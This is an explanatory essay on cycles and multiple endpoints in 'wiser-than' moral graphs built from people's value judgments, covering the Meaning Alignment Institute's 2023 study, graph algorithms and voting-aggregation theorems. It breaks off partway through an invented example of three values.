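# Cycles and multiple endpoints in graphs of which values people judge wiser

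## What a wiser-than graph is and how to find its cycles and endpoints

A wiser-than graph shows which values people judge wiser than others. Each point is a value, and an arrow runs from value X to value Y when people, thinking about a particular kind of situation, judge that somebody who moved from X to Y became wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation that studies which values AI systems should follow, built such a graph from the answers of 500 Americans in 2023 and calls it a moral graph. The idea is to follow the arrows to where they end and have an AI system act on the values there. But arrows that come from many people's answers can form a cycle, so that following them never ends, or they can lead to several endpoints with no arrow between them.

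### One judgment

In one scenario in the institute's study, a parent asks ChatGPT how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Participants proposed values that ChatGPT should use in its answer, including "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reproduces the two values as other participants then saw them, along with a short story by the language model GPT-4 about someone who moved from discipline to curiosity. The narrator used to live by routines and role models and mostly felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of reading without a routine to enforce it, and the narrator concluded that curiosity leads to achievement more sustainably than discipline does.

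The participant judged whether this person had become wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the study, points out that nobody asks participants which value they like more. A "yes" is a vote for an arrow from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity.

Each arrow connects two value cards, which are short written descriptions of what a person attends to when choosing by a certain value. The card for Igniting Curiosity lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the person towards their passions. Only things that matter in themselves belong on a card. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy would belong on a card. The graph uses cards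 because single words are too vague to compare. Klingefjord and colleagues show three different cards that people would ordinarily call honesty: one is about matching claims to evidence, one about wording things so that the listener cannot misread them, and one about whether the words feel true to the speaker. An arrow between "honesty" and "kindness" would mean little if voters had different kinds of honesty in mind.

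Each vote also has a context, a short phrase describing the kind of situation where the judgment applies. The context for the discipline story was "When motivation is an issue", and another context in the study was "When advising someone in distress".

"Wiser" has a narrower meaning here than "better". Klingefjord and colleagues define it so that a person considers Y wiser than X in a context if, having learned to choose by Y, she no longer needs to choose by X in that context. They describe two ways this can happen. Y may clarify what was really important about X all along, which the philosopher Charles Taylor called an epistemic gain. Or Y may balance X against another concern, for instance by showing when honesty should come before tact, which makes Y what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a more comprehensive value. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's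 August 2023 proposal for the study, likewise says that if Y is more comprehensive than X, considering Y alone is enough.

This test is demanding because someone may admire curiosity more than discipline and still need discipline on the days when curiosity fails, in which case she should answer "no". It also rules out moves to a different concern. Participants did not agree on a "better" option between Igniting Curiosity and a third value about a healthy family environment, because a parent who moves from one to the other has decided that something else matters, rather than come to understand the old concern more deeply. It is less certain that participants apply the test. The researchers wrote the story instructions to suggest it, but they concede that this does not guarantee that people mean "wiser" in the intended sense.

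### What the graph is for

Klingefjord and colleagues offer the moral graph as an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. In its simplest form, the graph is a list of triples, each with a context, a value card, and a second card that people consider wiser in that context. A developer would take a question put to the chatbot, identify the context, and look up the highest-ranking value for that context. Human annotators or another language model would then rate possible answers by how well each one follows the card, and the developer would use the ratings to train the model. The lookup is repeated at every turn of a conversation, so if the user starts to panic halfway through, a different context applies and probably a different value. The 2023 study ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages.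 *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a more recent statement of the programme, also uses graph algorithms to identify a group's wisest values, then uses those values to generate or select responses.

The Meaning Alignment Institute argues for using arrows, rather than a simpler vote on values, because arrows let people's judgments build on one another. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The institute thinks it might then be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, since Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this. The designer chooses how far up such a chain to go.

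The step from Alice to Carla assumes that "wiser than" carries over from one link to the next, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They think the assumption holds for at least one step and that anything further needs more research. A chain of arrows is therefore an inference from the judgments people made about each single arrow, and quite possibly nobody in the study compared the chain's two ends.

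### Paths, cycles and components

The terms below come from graph theory and apply to one context at a time, so an arrow about distress and an arrow about motivation do not form a chain.

A *path* is a chain of arrows, each starting where the previous one ended. In a wiser-than graph, it represents a series of upgrades. A *cycle* is a path that returns to the value it started from. Under the definition in Tarjan's *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms* (1972), no other value may occur twice in a cycle.

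A *strongly connected component* is a set of values in which a path leads from each value to every other, and which can't be enlarged without losing that property. Several overlapping cycles can make up one component. A value that lies on no cycle is a component by itself. Every value belongs to exactly one component, because if paths run both ways between X and Y and between Y and Z, they also run both ways between X and Z.

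A *terminal component* is a strongly connected component that no arrow leaves, so a chain of upgrades that enters it stays there. If it contains only one value, that value is a *terminal value*. Knuth (2023), in *The Art of Computer Programming, Volume 4 Pre-Fascicle 12A*, calls a terminal component a sink component. Son, Christensen and colleagues (2012), in *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor*, call it a "rank-sink", where a walker who only follows the arrows gets trapped.

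Shrinking every component to a single point and keeping only the arrows between different components gives a graph with no cycles. If a cycle ran from component K to component L and back, a path would lead from any value in K to any value in L and back again. All of these values would then be mutually reachable, so K and L would be one component. Chandra and Lenny (2015) give the same argument in lecture slides for an algorithms course at the University of Illinois.

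A finite graph without cycles must have at least one point that no arrow leaves. A walk that follows the arrows can never return to a point it has visited, since that would be a cycle. Because the graph is finite, the walk must eventually stop, and it can only stop at a point that no arrow leaves. That point is a terminal component of the original graph. The walk can start from any value, so every value has a path to at least one terminal component. If there is only one, every value leads to it.

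This means that a wiser-than graph always has an endpoint of some kind, no matter how confused the answers behind it are. Knuth gives an example that takes the first 42 digits of pi in pairs and reads each pair as an arrow, so that 31 becomes an arrow from 3 to 1. The ten digits fall into five components, the largest containing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the only component with no arrow leading out of it is the digit 7. These arrows have nothing to do with wisdom, yet the graph still has an endpoint, as every finite graph does, so the existence of an endpoint is not by itself evidence about values.

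### An example with eight values

Here is an invented graph with eight values in a single context.

```
P ---+
Q ---+---> S
R ---+

T ---> A ---> B ---> C
       ^             |
       +-------------+
```

It has seven arrows. P, Q and R each point to S. T points to A, and A, B and C form a loop.

The first step in finding the components by hand is to find the cycles. The only cycle runs from A to B to C and back to A, so these three values form a component. T can reach them but isn't part of the component, because no arrow leads back to T. P, Q, R, S and T lie on no cycle, so each is its own component, making six in total. The next step is to check which components have arrows to other components. P, Q, R and T each have one. S has no outgoing arrows, and A, B and C have one each, all of which stay inside the loop. The graph therefore has two terminal components, the value S and the loop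 A-B-C.

Someone who accepts every upgrade ends at S if they start from P, Q or R, but enters the loop and keeps going around it if they start from T. No arrow joins the two halves, so the graph doesn't show whether S is wiser than A, B or C.

### Finding the components by algorithm

A graph of eight values is small enough to analyze by hand. For larger graphs, the standard tool is the algorithm in Tarjan's 1972 paper. It uses depth-first search, which explores a graph by following untried arrows from the value it reached most recently and backs up to the value it came from when none are left.

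The search numbers each value when it first gets there and puts the value on a pile. It also gives each value a second number, the "low number", which starts out equal to the first and drops if the search finds a way back to an earlier value that is still on the pile. When the search has tried every arrow from a value, it compares the two numbers. If they are equal, there is no way back from this value to anything earlier. The value and everything above it on the pile then form one component, and the search takes them off together.

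On the eight-value graph, starting at P, it goes like this:

1. P gets number 1 and leads to S, which gets number 2. S has no arrows, so its low number is still 2, and S comes off the pile as a component. The search backs up to P, which comes off as well.
2. Q gets number 3. Its only arrow leads to S, which is no longer on the pile and has no effect. Q comes off alone, and so does R, with number 4.
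3. T gets number 5, and the search runs on through A (6), B (7) and C (8). The arrow from C leads back to A, which is still on the pile, so the low number of C drops to 6.
4. Backing up, B also gets the low number 6. At A the two numbers are equal, so A, B and C come off together.
5. T still has the low number 5, because nothing in the loop leads back to it. It comes off alone.

The search numbers every value once and follows every arrow once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of values plus the number of arrows. Speed hardly matters for a graph of values, which is small, but the same kind of decomposition also works on very large graphs. Son and colleagues report that the 281,903 web pages of Stanford University's domain fall into 29,914 components, the largest of which has 150,532 pages. The SciPy library for scientific computing includes a version of the search by Pearce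 that uses less memory, so no one needs to write the code.

One more pass over the arrows identifies the terminal components. Any component with an arrow to another component is crossed off, and those that remain are terminal. In the example, the arrows from P, Q, R and T eliminate four components, leaving S and the loop.

### The shapes a graph can have

Adding or removing an arrow or two turns the example into each of the other shapes that matter.

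| Change to the example | Terminal components | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | S and the loop A-B-C | Several endpoints, one of them a loop |
| Remove C→A | S and C | Several endpoints, no cycle anywhere |
| Add S→A | The loop A-B-C | One terminal loop |
| Add C→S | S | One terminal value, with a loop lower down |
| Add S→A, remove C→A | C | One terminal value, no cycle anywhere |

Taken at face value, a single terminal value suggests that people agree on where moral learning leads in this context, even if they start from different places. The developer then knows which value to use. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in its August 2023 proposal that a graph without cycles could be said to have a clear "wisdom gradient" on which participants roughly agree. But as the second row of the table shows, a graph without cycles can still have two terminal values, so participants can agree on which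 changes are wiser without agreeing on a single wisest value.

A single terminal loop narrows eight values down to three but doesn't help choose among them. Read literally, each link means that someone who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other one, so B replaces A, C replaces B, and A replaces C. If one person held all three views and carried them over from link to link, each value would make the other two unnecessary, so they would be close to one value in three wordings. The institute instead expected cycles where groups stop asking what is wise and defend their own interests, each claiming that its value is the more comprehensive one. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise expect cycles on questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and say that their process has no answer to them beyond separate models for different people or some other method,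 such as voting. The loop looks the same whether the values are near-synonyms or the groups behind them are in a power struggle.

Several terminal components suggest that people's upgrades lead to different endpoints, with no upgrade from one to another. These endpoints need not conflict. A parent can value both curiosity and a healthy family environment without either replacing the other, and a good answer might draw on both. Where the graph doesn't rank two values, Klingefjord and colleagues call the result pluralistic and leave the choice to the model. However, a graph can also have several terminal components because people are split into rival camps, or because nobody was asked to compare the values.

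A loop lower down with a way out seems the least troubling kind. People may be confused or divided about A, B and C, but with the arrow from C to S, every chain of upgrades can still reach S and can end only there. The loop therefore doesn't change the endpoint, but this depends on that one arrow. If the people who compared C with S had answered differently, the loop would be one of the graph's two endpoints.

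## Turning people's judgments into arrows

In the eight-value example, whether the loop was an endpoint depended on one arrow, from C to S. In a real graph, every arrow depends on choices that researchers and a language model make before anyone counts a vote. Some of these choices can create a cycle or an extra endpoint, and others can hide one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 study is the main real case, so this section follows its procedure step by step.

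### From an interview to a card

The institute recruited 500 people through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. The sample was representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, the parent asks about the ten-year-old and his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

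A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People tend to reply with rules, goals or slogans, so the chatbot kept asking what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. It could ask what good thing a rule protects, when the person had last lived by the value, or whom they admire for living by it. It then drafted a card, which the participant could edit. The process produced a card for 97% of participants.

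A card can leave out part of what a participant meant. One participant began by writing that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After a long exchange, the chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for fellow Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her, but the card isn't limited to Christians, so anyone who later voted on it was judging a broader value than the one she held.

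The next step merges duplicates. Before the participant sees the finished card, the software searches a pool of existing cards, initially empty, for ones with similar content. A language model then checks whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards match only if people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things, and if the participants they came from would regard any difference as an oversight. If there is a match, the participant sees the older card and rates how well it represents them. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool. Klingefjord and colleagues later asked participants about these merges, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

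### From cards to stories

While participants are still joining, a language model clusters cards whose values could plausibly be less wise or wiser versions of one another. GPT-4 then writes stories about people who move from one value to another within a cluster. It first identifies what the two values have in common, then what became clearer about the old value, and finally how each item on the old card changes. For the move from discipline to curiosity, it identified a sense of achievement and personal growth as what the two values had in common.

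The model proposes both the pair of values and the direction, and participants only react to the proposal. A loop can appear only if the model's stories together form one, or if the researchers count a "less wise" answer as a vote for the reverse arrow. If the stories always followed a fixed order of moral progress, with curiosity coming after discipline, for example, they would produce few loops whatever the participants believed. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to model bias and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that real stories from participants' own chats might one day replace the generated ones.

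Each participant judges three stories, which the software chooses by cosine distance to the participant's own value. A language model turns the text of each card into a long list of numbers, and the cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists, so cards on similar themes are close together. Someone whose card is about faith will mostly read stories about faith. The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 proposal described a narrower task, in which participants would judge only whether another value was more comprehensive than their own.

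A language model also generates the context of each story as short phrases based on the scenario. Participants see the phrase when they vote.

Klingefjord and colleagues list three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "not sure". The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report lists four: the move increases wisdom, it decreases wisdom, it is to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant is unsure. The difference matters for finding cycles because a plain "no" could mean either that the old value was wiser or that the two are unrelated, and only the former is evidence for an arrow in the opposite direction.

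### Which links become arrows

In the simplest version of the rule, from the 2024 paper by Klingefjord and colleagues, an arrow exists if a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a context. The October 2023 report uses stricter tests, which the three invented links below illustrate. Each link has 20 voters, none of whom chose the fourth answer, "unrelated".

| Link | Wiser | Less wise | Not sure | Entropy |
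|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 bits |
| B→C | 13 | 3 | 4 | 1.28 bits |
| C→A | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1.41 bits |

The researchers first discard any link where a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way. C→A would probably fail this test, since 30% of its voters see the move as a loss of wisdom. The report doesn't give a number for "substantial" and refers readers to the code for details.

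They then look for low entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread. An answer given by a share *p* of voters contributes *p* times the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p*, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions. For A→B, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which contribute 0.26, 0.33 and 0.33, or 0.92 bits in total. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a unanimous vote to a maximum of 2 bits for an even split over four answers.

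Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is popular. It would be 0 if all 20 voters were unsure, so a link also needs agreement on the direction. A link with 16 votes in favor and 4 against has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while one with 10 in favor, nobody against and 10 unsure has 1 bit. A strict entropy limit can therefore remove a link that no one opposes and keep one that a fifth of the voters reject, so the direction test has to detect opposition.

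The last rule, given in the report's limitations section, is that the institute does not draw any arrow that would create a loop in the graph.

### What the 2023 study counted

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in it and ignored its arrows when they aggregated the graph. They don't report how long the cycle was, which values were in it or how people had voted on its links. It is also unclear why the cycle formed, since the no-loop rule of the previous October should have prevented it. Perhaps the institute found and removed loops only after building the graph, or perhaps it changed the rule.

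The rates of disagreement don't match either. According to the October 2023 report, 71 candidate links had enough votes to consider, and the institute dropped 2 of them, just under 3%, because people disagreed about the direction. Klingefjord and colleagues write that they omitted unresolved conflicts "about 4% of the time", without saying what the percentage is a share of. The 71 candidates also can't have produced 100 arrows. The later figure may include more votes, use a lower threshold or count the same pair once for each context, but neither source explains the difference.

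Both counts suggest that open disagreement about direction was rare among the links that people voted on. Those links were a small part of what people could have compared, since 85 values make 3,570 pairs and 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. Each link also got few votes. With three stories each, 500 participants give at most 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per arrow on average. With so few votes, two or three people changing their minds could add or remove many of the arrows.

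To check the result, the researchers showed participants their own value in the graph next to two neighbors, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. Eighty-nine percent agreed that their value was in a fair position. This is good evidence that people accept single arrows around their own value, but it would not reveal a cycle. Every value in a cycle has one wiser neighbor and one less wise neighbor, so its position can look fair to the person who proposed it.

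### How each choice affects cycles and endpoints

The three invented links show how much depends on the threshold for keeping an arrow. The votes are the same in every row below.

| Rule for keeping an arrow | Arrows kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of all voters say "wiser" | A→B, B→C, C→A | One loop |
| At least 60% of all voters | A→B, B→C | One endpoint, C |
| At least 75% of all voters | A→B | Two endpoints, B and C |
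| At least 60%, leaving out "not sure" | A→B, B→C, C→A | One loop |

Raising the threshold can only remove arrows, so it can never create a cycle. It tends to hide cycles first, because a cycle disappears once its weakest arrow is removed. If the threshold keeps rising, values lose their last outgoing arrow and become endpoints. A low threshold keeps weak arrows, which connect values and may complete cycles. Anyone who reports a single endpoint at 60% should therefore also report the results at 50% and 75%.

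The last row shows the effect of the "not sure" answers. If they count in the total, C→A has 55% support and falls below the threshold. If the researchers leave them out, its support is 11 out of 17, or 65%, and the cycle reappears. Leaving them out has a similar effect to lowering the threshold, especially for links where many people were unsure. The institute's entropy test has the opposite effect because it treats "not sure" as a separate answer that adds to the spread. It tends to remove links that people found hard to judge, which hides cycles and creates endpoints.

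Merging cards can create a cycle or remove one. Suppose people judge listening wiser than advising, and guiding wiser than listening. This is a chain with one endpoint, guiding. If the software treats advising and guiding as the same value and merges their cards, the two arrows now connect the same two cards in opposite directions, forming a cycle. But if a loop consists of near-synonyms that belong on one card, merging them correctly removes the loop. Merging can also correct or distort the number of endpoints. Two wordings of one value at the top of the graph look like two endpoints until someone merges them, but a careless merge can make two different endpoints look like one.

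The order in which participants arrive may also matter. The pool starts out empty, so the first person to express a value sets the wording that later participants see and vote on. The same 500 people arriving in a different order might have produced slightly different cards and therefore different arrows.

The graph also depends on how finely contexts are divided. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make" as examples of contexts. People could reasonably judge comfort wiser than hard questions in the first and the reverse in the second. These judgments don't conflict in separate graphs, but pooling the contexts puts both arrows in one graph and produces a cycle, even though nobody has contradicted themselves. Pooling also tends to reduce the number of endpoints, because a value with no outgoing arrow in one context may have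 one in another. Splitting contexts finely tends to produce fewer cycles and more endpoints, and it spreads the same 1,500 answers over more graphs, so some links no longer have enough votes to count. In the study, how fine the contexts were depended largely on the phrases a language model wrote for them.

The graph also depends on which pairs of values people judge. Since stories connect only values in the same cluster, few arrows run between distant parts of the graph. If the clusters don't overlap, each has at least one endpoint, because every finite graph does. So two endpoints in different clusters may exist only because nobody read a story connecting them. Missing arrows can also hide cycles, because a cycle needs all its arrows.

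Choosing stories by closeness to the participant's own value also means that different people judge different links. The people who vote on A→B may mostly hold values like A or B, and few of them may see C→A. A cycle in the combined graph therefore need not match any one person's beliefs. The study also had little chance of detecting circular views in one person, because each participant judged only three stories. Those stories could cover a loop of three links only if they were exactly the right three, and they could never cover a longer loop.

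### What removing loops does to the evidence

Suppose the researchers use a simple majority, so that A→B, B→C and C→A all qualify, and then apply a no-loop rule. If they add the arrows from most to least support, they refuse C→A, and C becomes the endpoint. If they add each arrow as soon as it has enough votes, they may instead refuse A→B, the arrow with the most support, and A becomes the endpoint. If they ignore every arrow in the cycle, as the 2023 study did, A, B and C each become endpoints unless they have arrows to other values.

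In each version, the finished graph has no cycles because the rules remove them, however circular the votes were, so the graph cannot show that people's judgments were free of cycles. The October 2023 report lists as a result that the graph is coherent and does not point in conflicting directions that cancel out. The rules also exclude contested links, so much of that coherence was certain before anyone voted.

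The number of links the researchers had to remove is better evidence about circularity than the finished graph. There were only two contested links and one small cycle, which is evidence against widespread circularity among the links that got enough votes. But the graph is sparse, and a language model wrote its stories in directions it judged plausible. Estimating how many cycles such a graph would have by chance requires a statistical test.

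In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed handling cycles by undoing the arrows involved and erasing related votes. That may be sensible for training a model, since it keeps the model from taking sides between rival groups. But it would be a mistake for research, because those votes are the only record of who disagreed about what. Keeping a copy of the original votes would serve both purposes.

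### Released data and later graphs

The institute published an online explorer for the graph and open data about the participants and their contributions. According to the October 2023 report, the institute's code repository also has an export of the graph and an explanation of how the researchers aggregated it. Anyone looking for cycles should start from the individual votes and rebuild the arrows under several thresholds, because a finished list of arrows may already reflect the loop rule.

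The same report announced a larger graph, with 100 cases instead of 3 and participants from around the world. The institute put the cost of recruiting them and running the language model at $50,000. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and would soon know whether users preferred it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's project list describes a large-scale synthetic moral graph, built from data generated by a language model, as funded and in progress. It also mentions an unfunded proposal for a moral graph of San Francisco's housing policy debates.

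On *Wise AI*, a grant page for the synthetic follow-up, Klingefjord promised a dataset, an open-source model and an academic paper within four to six months. In his final report there, he says only that the project had found its funding elsewhere, and he gives no results about a graph. In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks which parts of its answers follow which values. The institute trained it on artificial conversations, using a chain of prompts to work out what to pay attention to in each user's situation. It published the data and code but no accompanying paper, and its description of the model doesn't mention wiser-than judgments, arrows or cycles. Even if the model was based on a synthetic graph, the arrows would record which values a language model rated wiser, not which ones 500 people did.

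In 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute turned to "full-stack alignment", which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. In July it announced a position paper and a website in *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*. The paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, describes the 2023 study again and suggests that moral graphs could guide AI representatives that negotiate for citizens. It reports no new graph and doesn't discuss cycles. Its open questions include whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees are possible for ways of combining people's values.

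The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which runs to February 2026, mentions no later moral graph either. Youngsam Chun presented a project called MORAL-GRAPH at a forum in Munich in May 2026. Judging by the abstract on the website of IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, the project has little in common with the 2023 study beyond the name. It concerns how language models encode moral values in the lists of numbers they use to represent text.

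## How cycles get into the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues don't explain how the one small cycle in the 2023 graph arose. A cycle can come from majority voting among people whose own views aren't circular, from showing different links to different people, from mixing contexts or cards, or from the relation "wiser than" itself. Only the last of these requires anyone to hold circular views.

### Majority voting

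In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority voting can produce a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose three groups of equal size judge the same three values in one context, and each group ranks them from least wise to wisest.

| Group | Order, least wise to wisest | A→B | B→C | C→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
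| 3 | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Support | | 67% | 67% | 67% |

All three arrows pass a majority vote and form a cycle, even though everyone has a clear favorite and nobody's own preferences form a cycle. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe three problems this causes in ordinary politics: coherent individuals produce an incoherent group opinion, no option is a stable winner, and the result may depend on the order of the votes.

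In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of arrows, as long as no pair of values has arrows in both directions. His construction uses two voters for each arrow. To get an arrow from X to Y, the first voter ranks X lowest, Y next, and all the other values above them in some order. The second voter ranks the other values lowest, in the reverse order, then X, then Y at the top. Both voters think Y is wiser than X, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Combining the voters for all the arrows produces the full pattern.

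By this recipe, 200 people with perfectly orderly opinions could produce any graph with 100 arrows, the number in the 2023 study, but only with tiny majorities. Each arrow would get the votes of its own two people and half of the other 198, or 101 out of 200 (50.5%). Cycles of such bare majorities are therefore very weak evidence about how individuals think. Cycles of large majorities are stronger evidence, because orderly opinions can give a cycle only limited support.

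### The most support a cycle can have

If *n* people each judge every link in a loop of *k* links, anyone who accepts all *k* has circular views. If nobody accepts them all, each person accepts at most *k* − 1 links, so the panel casts at most *n*(*k* − 1) votes in favor. Average support per link is then at most (*k* − 1)/*k* of the panel. The least-supported link can't exceed that average, so at least one link has support of (*k* − 1)/*k* or less.

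| Links in the loop | Highest possible support for the weakest link |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 85 | 98.8% |

Condorcet's three groups reach the limit exactly. A threshold above the limit prevents any loop of that length or shorter. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) derive this guarantee from a more general theorem and credit the original result to Craven (1971) and to Ferejohn and Grether (1974). The general theorem also covers thresholds that differ between links. For a loop of three, the thresholds only have to add up to more than 200%, so they could be 90% for one link and 56% for each of the others.

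The same counting can check real votes. The three invented links in the previous section had 16, 13 and 11 votes in favor out of 20, for a total of 40. If the same 20 people judged all three links, 40 is the most votes they could cast without anyone accepting the whole loop. So 20 coherent people could produce this loop, but only if each accepted exactly two links. With 43 votes, at least three people must have accepted the whole loop.

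The check works only if "not sure" answers stay in the total. Suppose a loop has three links, and three people each accept two of them and are unsure about the third, which is a different link for each person. Every link then has two votes in favor and none against. Leaving out the unsure answers gives every link 100% support, although no one accepted the whole loop.

### When different people judge each link

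The limit also fails when each link has its own panel. Suppose Condorcet's three groups hold the same opinions as before, but the software shows each person only one story, about the move that ends at the value they think wisest. Those who favor B then judge the move from A to B, those who favor C judge the move from B to C, and those who favor A judge the move from C to A. Everybody says "yes", so support for every link rises from 67% to 100% even though nobody has changed their mind.

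Now suppose the software shows people the move that starts from their favorite, and everyone says it is a loss of wisdom. If the researchers count these answers as votes for the reverse arrow, they get a loop in the other direction, from A to C to B and back to A, again with 100% support. So who reads which story can determine a loop's direction as well as its apparent strength.

The 2023 study was less extreme, but it chose each participant's three stories by closeness to that participant's own value, and people may well favor moves that end near their own value. Choosing the stories at random would mostly restore the limit, because the people who judged each link would then be a fair sample of one population. Only chance variation in small samples could then push a loop above the limit.

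### Can a better voting rule prevent cycles?

A natural response is to look for a rule that never creates a cycle from views that have none. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies the general case, in which each person supplies a graph on the same set of points and a rule combines the graphs into one. It examines whether the combined graph keeps a property that every individual graph has. Its main results are about *independent* rules, where whether an arrow appears depends only on who supports that arrow. Majority voting and all other fixed-threshold rules are independent.

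A graph is transitive if, whenever it has arrows from A to B and from B to C, it also has one from A to C. Endriss and Grandi prove that an independent rule can preserve transitivity only if it is an oligarchy, where an arrow appears exactly when every member of some fixed group accepts it. They assume that there are at least three points, and that the rule keeps arrows everyone accepts and adds none that nobody accepts. But transitivity is stricter than having no cycles. If one person supplies only A→B and another only B→C, the combined graph has no cycle, yet it isn't transitive because A→C is missing. Someone who only wants to avoid cycles might therefore hope for a milder result.

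The result for cycles is only slightly milder. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) is about graphs in which an arrow means that one argument attacks another, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the arrows mean. The result covers independent rules that are also *neutral*, which means that if a group's support is enough for one arrow, it is enough for any arrow. If there are at least as many points as people, every such rule that never creates a cycle gives at least one person a veto over every arrow.

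The proof considers the groups of people whose support is enough for an arrow to pass. Suppose each arrow in a loop is supported by one such group and rejected by everyone else. If nobody belongs to all of these groups, everyone rejects at least one arrow, so it is possible that nobody's own graph has a cycle and yet every arrow passes. Under a rule that prevents this, the groups must always have a member in common. When a loop can have as many arrows as there are people, this requires one person who belongs to every group that can pass an arrow, and who therefore has a veto.

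A panel of 15 people judging 85 values would fall under this theorem, and only a threshold of unanimity would rule out cycles. The theorem doesn't apply to 500 people judging 85 values, but by Dietrich and List's formula, an arrow would still need 495 of the 500 votes. Few arrows could get that many, so in practice a threshold can't rule out long cycles without removing almost every arrow from the graph.

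A rule can escape the theorem by giving up neutrality. If it accepts only arrows that follow a fixed order of values, no cycle can form. A rule can also give up independence, as the Meaning Alignment Institute did by refusing any arrow that would complete a loop. Dietrich and List analyze a similar procedure, in which a group votes on propositions one at a time and earlier decisions constrain later ones. They prove that changing the order of the votes can reverse the group's verdict on some proposition, unless the thresholds are high enough to prevent contradictions without the procedure. Refusing loops therefore leaves Condorcet's problem unsolved, because whoever sets the order can decide the outcome.

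Chen and Endriss assume that everyone judges the same set of points, but participants in the 2023 study did not. Endriss and Grandi suggest that their framework can also handle people who know only some of the points, if each person supplies arrows only between the ones she knows. An arrow she never saw then counts as one she didn't accept. With at most 15 votes per arrow on average, the typical arrow in the study would have the support of no more than 3% of the 500 participants. The theorems are better read as describing the difficulties that even an ideal survey, with everyone judging everything, would have.

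### Mixed contexts and merged cards

A loop can have unanimous support from a single panel, with no one thinking in circles, if its links come from different contexts. Suppose everyone agrees on three things:

- When someone is in distress, comfort is wiser than hard questions.
- When motivation is an issue, encouragement is wiser than comfort.
- When someone has a decision to make, hard questions are wiser than encouragement.

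Each context has one arrow and no cycle, but in a pooled graph the arrows run from hard questions to comfort to encouragement and back to hard questions. The limit on support doesn't apply, because a sensible person can accept all three arrows. To check for this kind of cycle, researchers can use the votes to draw a separate graph for each context. If the cycle disappears, pooling created it.

This works only if the recorded contexts capture the differences that mattered to voters. "When advising someone in distress" covers a bereavement, a panic attack and a failed exam, and people who agree about each of these may still vote differently if they picture different ones. Each link also has its own story about its own narrator, so two links with the same context label can describe quite different situations. Sorting the votes by label won't separate them.

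Merging the wrong cards can also turn a chain into a loop, and such mistakes seem most likely for the upgrades the method is designed to find. For example, a value that balances honesty against tact will resemble honesty and may even have the same name. If people judge tact wiser than blunt honesty, and the balancing value wiser than tact, merging the two kinds of honesty creates a loop between honesty and tact.

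The institute's strict test for merging should keep such cards apart if the language model applies it well. When a loop contains a card merged from several participants' cards, it makes sense to reread the originals before concluding anything about the participants.

### Is "wiser than" transitive?

Everything so far assumes that one person's judgments about one context form no loops. Whether that is true depends on what "wiser" means. The institute defines Y as wiser than X if someone who has learned to choose by Y no longer needs to choose by X. If this meant that Y covers everything X covers, the relation would be transitive. If C covers all of B, and B covers all of A, then C covers all of A. A loop could then contain only values that cover the same things.

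But the definition is weaker than this, since Y may replace X because it clarifies what was really important about X, and the rest of X can then be dropped. Here is an invented example of three values someone might use to help a friend in distress.

| Value | What the helper attends to |
|---|---|
| A | Practical help and company |
| B | Company and calm |
| C | Calm and practical help |

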